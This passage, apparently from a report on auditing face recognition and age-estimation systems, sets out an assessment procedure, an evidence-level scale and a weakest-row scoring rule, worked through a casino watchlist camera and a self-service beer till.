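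Resaro, another testing company, compared face recognition products that run on the camera or a nearby device instead of a distant server. It tested every vendor's product with the same end-to-end procedure, using images made to resemble the buyer's working conditions. The tests included presentation attacks, and Resaro looked for the causes of missed detections and false alarms. It also measured computing demands and compared results by gender and skin colour.

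The main finding was that buyers have to make trade-offs, for example between speed and accuracy. Image quality and the size of the face in the picture also affected performance. The entry doesn't give error rates, identify the vendors, or report how any product handled the presentation attacks.

Resaro's reasons for not relying on NIST's results are more useful to other assessors. NIST's tests are designed for powerful servers, which a small device can't match. Some vendors also don't sell the algorithm they submitted to NIST, so a highly ranked algorithm may not be available to customers. Resaro calls its own result a snapshot and advises testing again after a major upgrade.

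The two entries served the catalogue's purpose, which is to explain methods, and a client who pays for an assessment may not want its weaknesses online. But each company could have published a one-page summary with the product's name, version and success rate for each type of attack, while keeping its attack methods private. Without such a summary, the next buyer has to pay for the same work again.

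### The assessment, step by step

A casino's door camera, which looks for banned gamblers, shows how the steps fit together.

The reviewer first writes down what the system decides, who would want to fool or misuse it, and which parts of it those people can access or influence. At the casino, a gambler wants to avoid a match and can choose what he wears. A guard can add names to the watchlist and might add someone because of a personal quarrel. The reviewer also records the software version, threshold, camera and staff procedure, because all later evidence has to match them.

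The reviewer then selects the attacks that apply. Guests don't supply the camera, so the reviewer skips the tests that use virtual cameras on phones and instead runs an intrusion test of the cables and network. Masks stay on the list, since a gambler can wear one. Each exclusion needs a published reason, because otherwise an operator could improve its score by declaring its worst weakness irrelevant.

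The reviewer then collects existing evidence from laboratories' lists, government tests and the vendor, noting the places searched and the people asked. The reviewer also files any certificates for other versions of the system, but evidence for the deployed version still counts as missing.

The reviewer fills the gaps with new tests, starting with attacks that are both cheap and harmful. Before testing any attack, the reviewer should measure ordinary performance. iTeh Standards' *Personal identification* describes a European method that follows the same order, with evaluators testing a biometric product's functions and performance in one phase and its resistance to attacks in the next. At the casino, this means checking how often the camera recognises banned volunteers who make no attempt to hide. If it misses half of them, a test with hats will show little about how well hats prevent recognition.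 The operator will probably also change the settings, and the reviewer would then need to repeat the attack tests.

The reviewer should test misuse controls separately, using planted requests and attempts to export the watchlist. They should first learn how staff actually work, which may differ from the written procedure. For instance, if guards share one password, the reviewer can't tell who ran each search, even from a complete search log.

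After scoring, the reviewer sets a date for the next assessment. One year is a reasonable default for attack tests, shorter than FIDO's three-year certificate, because tools for making false faces improve quickly. The next assessment should happen sooner if the system or its purpose changes. For example, if the casino starts sharing its watchlist with other casinos, the misuse tests are out of date even if the software hasn't changed.

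### Five questions and the evidence for each

The table gives the least evidence that could support a positive finding in each family. The earlier sections describe the tests themselves.

| Family | Question | Measure | Minimum evidence | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False faces | Does the system accept a photograph, screen or mask? | Missed-attack rate for each artefact type, with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold | ISO/IEC 30107-3 report on the version in use, plus a trial on the operator's devices | Laboratory for the report, operator or laboratory for the trial |
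| Injected video | Can anyone feed false video in behind the camera? | Routes that work and false content accepted | CEN/TS 18099 evaluation of every customer version, or an intrusion test for a fixed camera | Laboratory or intrusion testers |
| Altered appearance | Can a person avoid a match or change an estimate? | Results for the same volunteers with and without each change | Trial with volunteers at the deployed camera | Operator, university or laboratory |
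| Corrupted data | Could someone have tampered with the training data or enrolled faces? | Morphs accepted, backdoor tests failed, models with no traceable origin | Audited record of models and data, plus an enrolment trial where people enrol | Vendor for the records, outside auditor for the check |
| Misuse of results | Can staff or thieves use results or stored faces without permission? | Planted requests blocked, noticed and missed, and faces rebuilt from templates | Planted-request test, log audit and deletion test | Outside auditor, with the operator's consent |

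The first two rows need separate tests, but finding a laboratory for them is becoming easier. Mayhew (2026) reports in *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge* that the number of qualified independent laboratories is increasing. The fourth row is the hardest to fill, and a favorable result there is weaker evidence than in the other rows because no test can rule out every trigger.

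An operator can often supply evidence about a vendor's product, because it has no reason to flatter the vendor. But it can't be the only source of evidence for the last row, because there it would be describing its own conduct, as when a police force reports no misuse of its searches.

### A scale for the evidence

Each row has a finding of "shown to resist", "shown to fail" or "not shown", and a level from 0 to 3 for the quality of the evidence behind that finding.

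| Level | What has an outsider got to go on? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing published that is traceable to the product | The anonymous entries in the Rally |
| 1 | A vendor's claim, without an independent report | Oz Forensics' LinkedIn post about its injection test |
| 2 | An independent test of a component, or of another version or setting | iBeta's letter on Identy's liveness software |
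| 3 | An independent test of the deployed version, at the operator's settings | *PC Gamer*'s trial of Discord's age check |

In the last example, Discord's check failed a crude test. A high evidence level means only that the finding is well supported, whether it is good or bad. To be scored "shown to resist", a row needs level 3 evidence and a result within the reviewer's limit.

The assessment requires level 3 evidence even when a vendor has a clean laboratory certificate, because the finding is about the whole system rather than one component. The certificate still counts as level 2 evidence, which reduces the remaining work. If it covers the version in use, the operator may need only a short trial on its own devices to reach level 3.

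A vendor that tests its own product and publishes the full method stays at level 1 until someone outside repeats the test.

### Why the weakest row limits the result

The overall finding is the worst finding in any applicable row. From worst to best, the possible findings are "shown to fail", "not shown" and "shown to resist". The overall evidence level is the lowest in any applicable row.

Suppose attacks from the five families succeed against a system 1%, 60%, 2%, 1% and 1% of the time. The average is 13%, but a fraudster who can use any of the five will choose the second and succeed 60% of the time. If the vendor eliminates the other four weaknesses, the average falls to 12%, but the fraudster still succeeds 60% of the time.

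Averaging evidence levels causes a similar problem. Here are two invented products:

| Family | Product X | Product Y |
|---|---|---|
| False faces | 3 | 2 |
| Injected video | 0 | 2 |
| Altered appearance | 3 | 2 |
| Corrupted data | 3 | 3 |
| Misuse of results | 3 | 3 |
| **Average** | **2.4** | **2.4** |
| **Lowest row** | **0** | **2** |

Product X has excellent evidence for four families but none for injected video, the method used to defeat the shopping platform in the Hangzhou case. A buyer can't see this gap from the average.

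According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the European Commission's method for judging how an AI system affects fundamental rights also avoids averaging its results across rights. It uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, with no numeric scores. Good results for other rights therefore can't hide a serious threat to privacy. The capping rule goes further because the worst row determines the headline result.

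One objection is that the weakest row may describe an attack that nobody would attempt. That is a reason to re-examine the threat model, and perhaps to exclude the row with a published explanation, but not to keep the row and let the others offset it.

The stronger objection is that the rule will give nearly every product the same headline. Few vendors publish anything about backdoors, so "not shown" in that row would cap the headline for almost every product, and a vendor that spent a year improving its other four rows would see no change in it. The remedy for this problem is to print the five rows directly beneath the headline, so that a buyer can compare products row by row. If the evidence supports it, the reviewer can also make a narrower positive statement, such as "shown to resist printed photographs and phone screens". This is useful to a buyer and does not imply that the product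 resists masks.

### A shop's age check, scored

A hypothetical shop in the EU sells beer at a self-service till. A camera above the screen estimates the customer's age. If the estimate is 25 or more, the till approves the sale. Otherwise, it calls an assistant to check ID. The legal age to buy beer there is 18. The attacker is usually a sixteen-year-old with little money, plenty of time and friends who will share any trick that works.

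The vendor has published one document, a certificate from an accredited laboratory. It shows that version 4.2 of the liveness check stopped every printed photograph and phone screen in a test on a tablet. The till runs version 4.6 with a different camera, under strip lights. The reviewer finds nothing else, and the vendor doesn't answer his letter.

| Family | What the public can find out | Evidence level | Finding |
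|---|---|---|---|
| False faces | Certificate for an older version of one component, on a tablet | 2 | Not shown |
| Injected video | Nothing about the camera's cable, the till's ports or the network | 0 | Not shown |
| Altered appearance | Nothing about make-up, false beards or hats | 0 | Not shown |
| Corrupted data | Nothing about the origin of the age model | 0 | Not shown |
| Misuse of results | Nothing about who sees the pictures or when the till deletes them | 0 | Not shown |
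| **Overall** | | **0** | **Not shown** |

The reviewer considered excluding two rows but kept both. The injection row stays because the till stands unattended at night, cleaners and repair staff can reach its ports, and the supplier may have remote access, even though a teenager is unlikely to unplug a camera in front of other customers. The row for corrupted data no longer covers morphs and template updates, since nobody enrols at the till. It still covers training data because the same model may run in thousands of shops, and people would buy a sticker that made it add ten years to its age estimate for any face.

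The assessment should cover misuse as well, even though the system does not collect names. If the till keeps pictures, a manager could run them through a face search to look for suspected shoplifters.

The certificate has some value, because a shop should prefer this product to one with no evidence, other things being equal. But the shop can't label the till "security tested", because the test did not cover disguise with a beard, attacks through the cable or misuse of the archive.

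### Three documents that would change the result

The assessment should include a test report on the installed till. A laboratory or university tests version 4.6 in the shop, at the threshold of 25. Volunteers aged 16 and 17, with parental consent, try to buy a dummy product with and without make-up, false beards and hats. They also hold up photographs, screen images and paper masks of older people, and an older friend leans into the camera's view while the volunteer pays. Adults use the same till so that the testers can count unnecessary ID checks. This report would supply level 3 evidence for false faces and altered appearance.

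To cover corrupted data, the assessment should include a model record checked by an auditor. The vendor lists every trained model in the till, the sources of its training data, who can change them, and the backdoor tests it ran. The auditor checks the list against the vendor's files, repeats a sample of the backdoor tests on the till's own model, and confirms that the tested model's cryptographic fingerprint matches that of the model in the till.

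The third document is a security audit of the shop, covering injected video and misuse. Intrusion testers try to break in through the cable, ports, network and remote connection. The auditor plants forbidden requests, such as a manager's attempt to export a week of pictures, and checks whether deleted pictures are really gone.

If every result is within the limits, the overall finding rises from "not shown" (level 0) to "shown to resist" (level 3). Two of the three documents would not be enough, because at least one row would still be empty.

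Publication can also make the result worse. Suppose the reviewer decided in advance that no more than 3 of 60 underage volunteers may get through with any one disguise. None gets through undisguised, 2 do with make-up, and 9 do with a false beard. The appearance row and the overall result both become "shown to fail", however good the other two documents are.

The shop can then raise the threshold to 30 and repeat the beard test. If 2 of 60 now get through, the row passes. The earlier successes against photographs and masks still count, because a higher threshold can't approve anyone the lower one stopped. But the testers must measure again how many adults have to show ID. If that share rises from 20% to 35%, the shop needs more assistants at the tills, and a manager short of staff will be tempted to lower the threshold again. Doing so wouldn't change the model or the software version, so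 the published report should state the threshold, and the next audit should check it.

For readers to check these findings, the three documents must identify the tester, date, software version and settings, and give the number of attempts and successes for each kind of attack.

Much of the rest can stay confidential. The auditor can report that false beards worked in 9 of 60 attempts without naming the style, glue or seller. The vendor can keep its source code, training photographs and model files private, since a fingerprint identifies a file without revealing its contents. The auditor can state that one port was open and that the shop has sealed it, without including the wiring diagram. If a backdoor test finds a working trigger, the auditor can keep the pattern secret. The report doesn't need to include volunteers' names or faces.

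The threshold is the only setting a shop may be reluctant to publish. Keeping it secret would help little, because teenagers can work out roughly where it is by watching which customers have to show ID.
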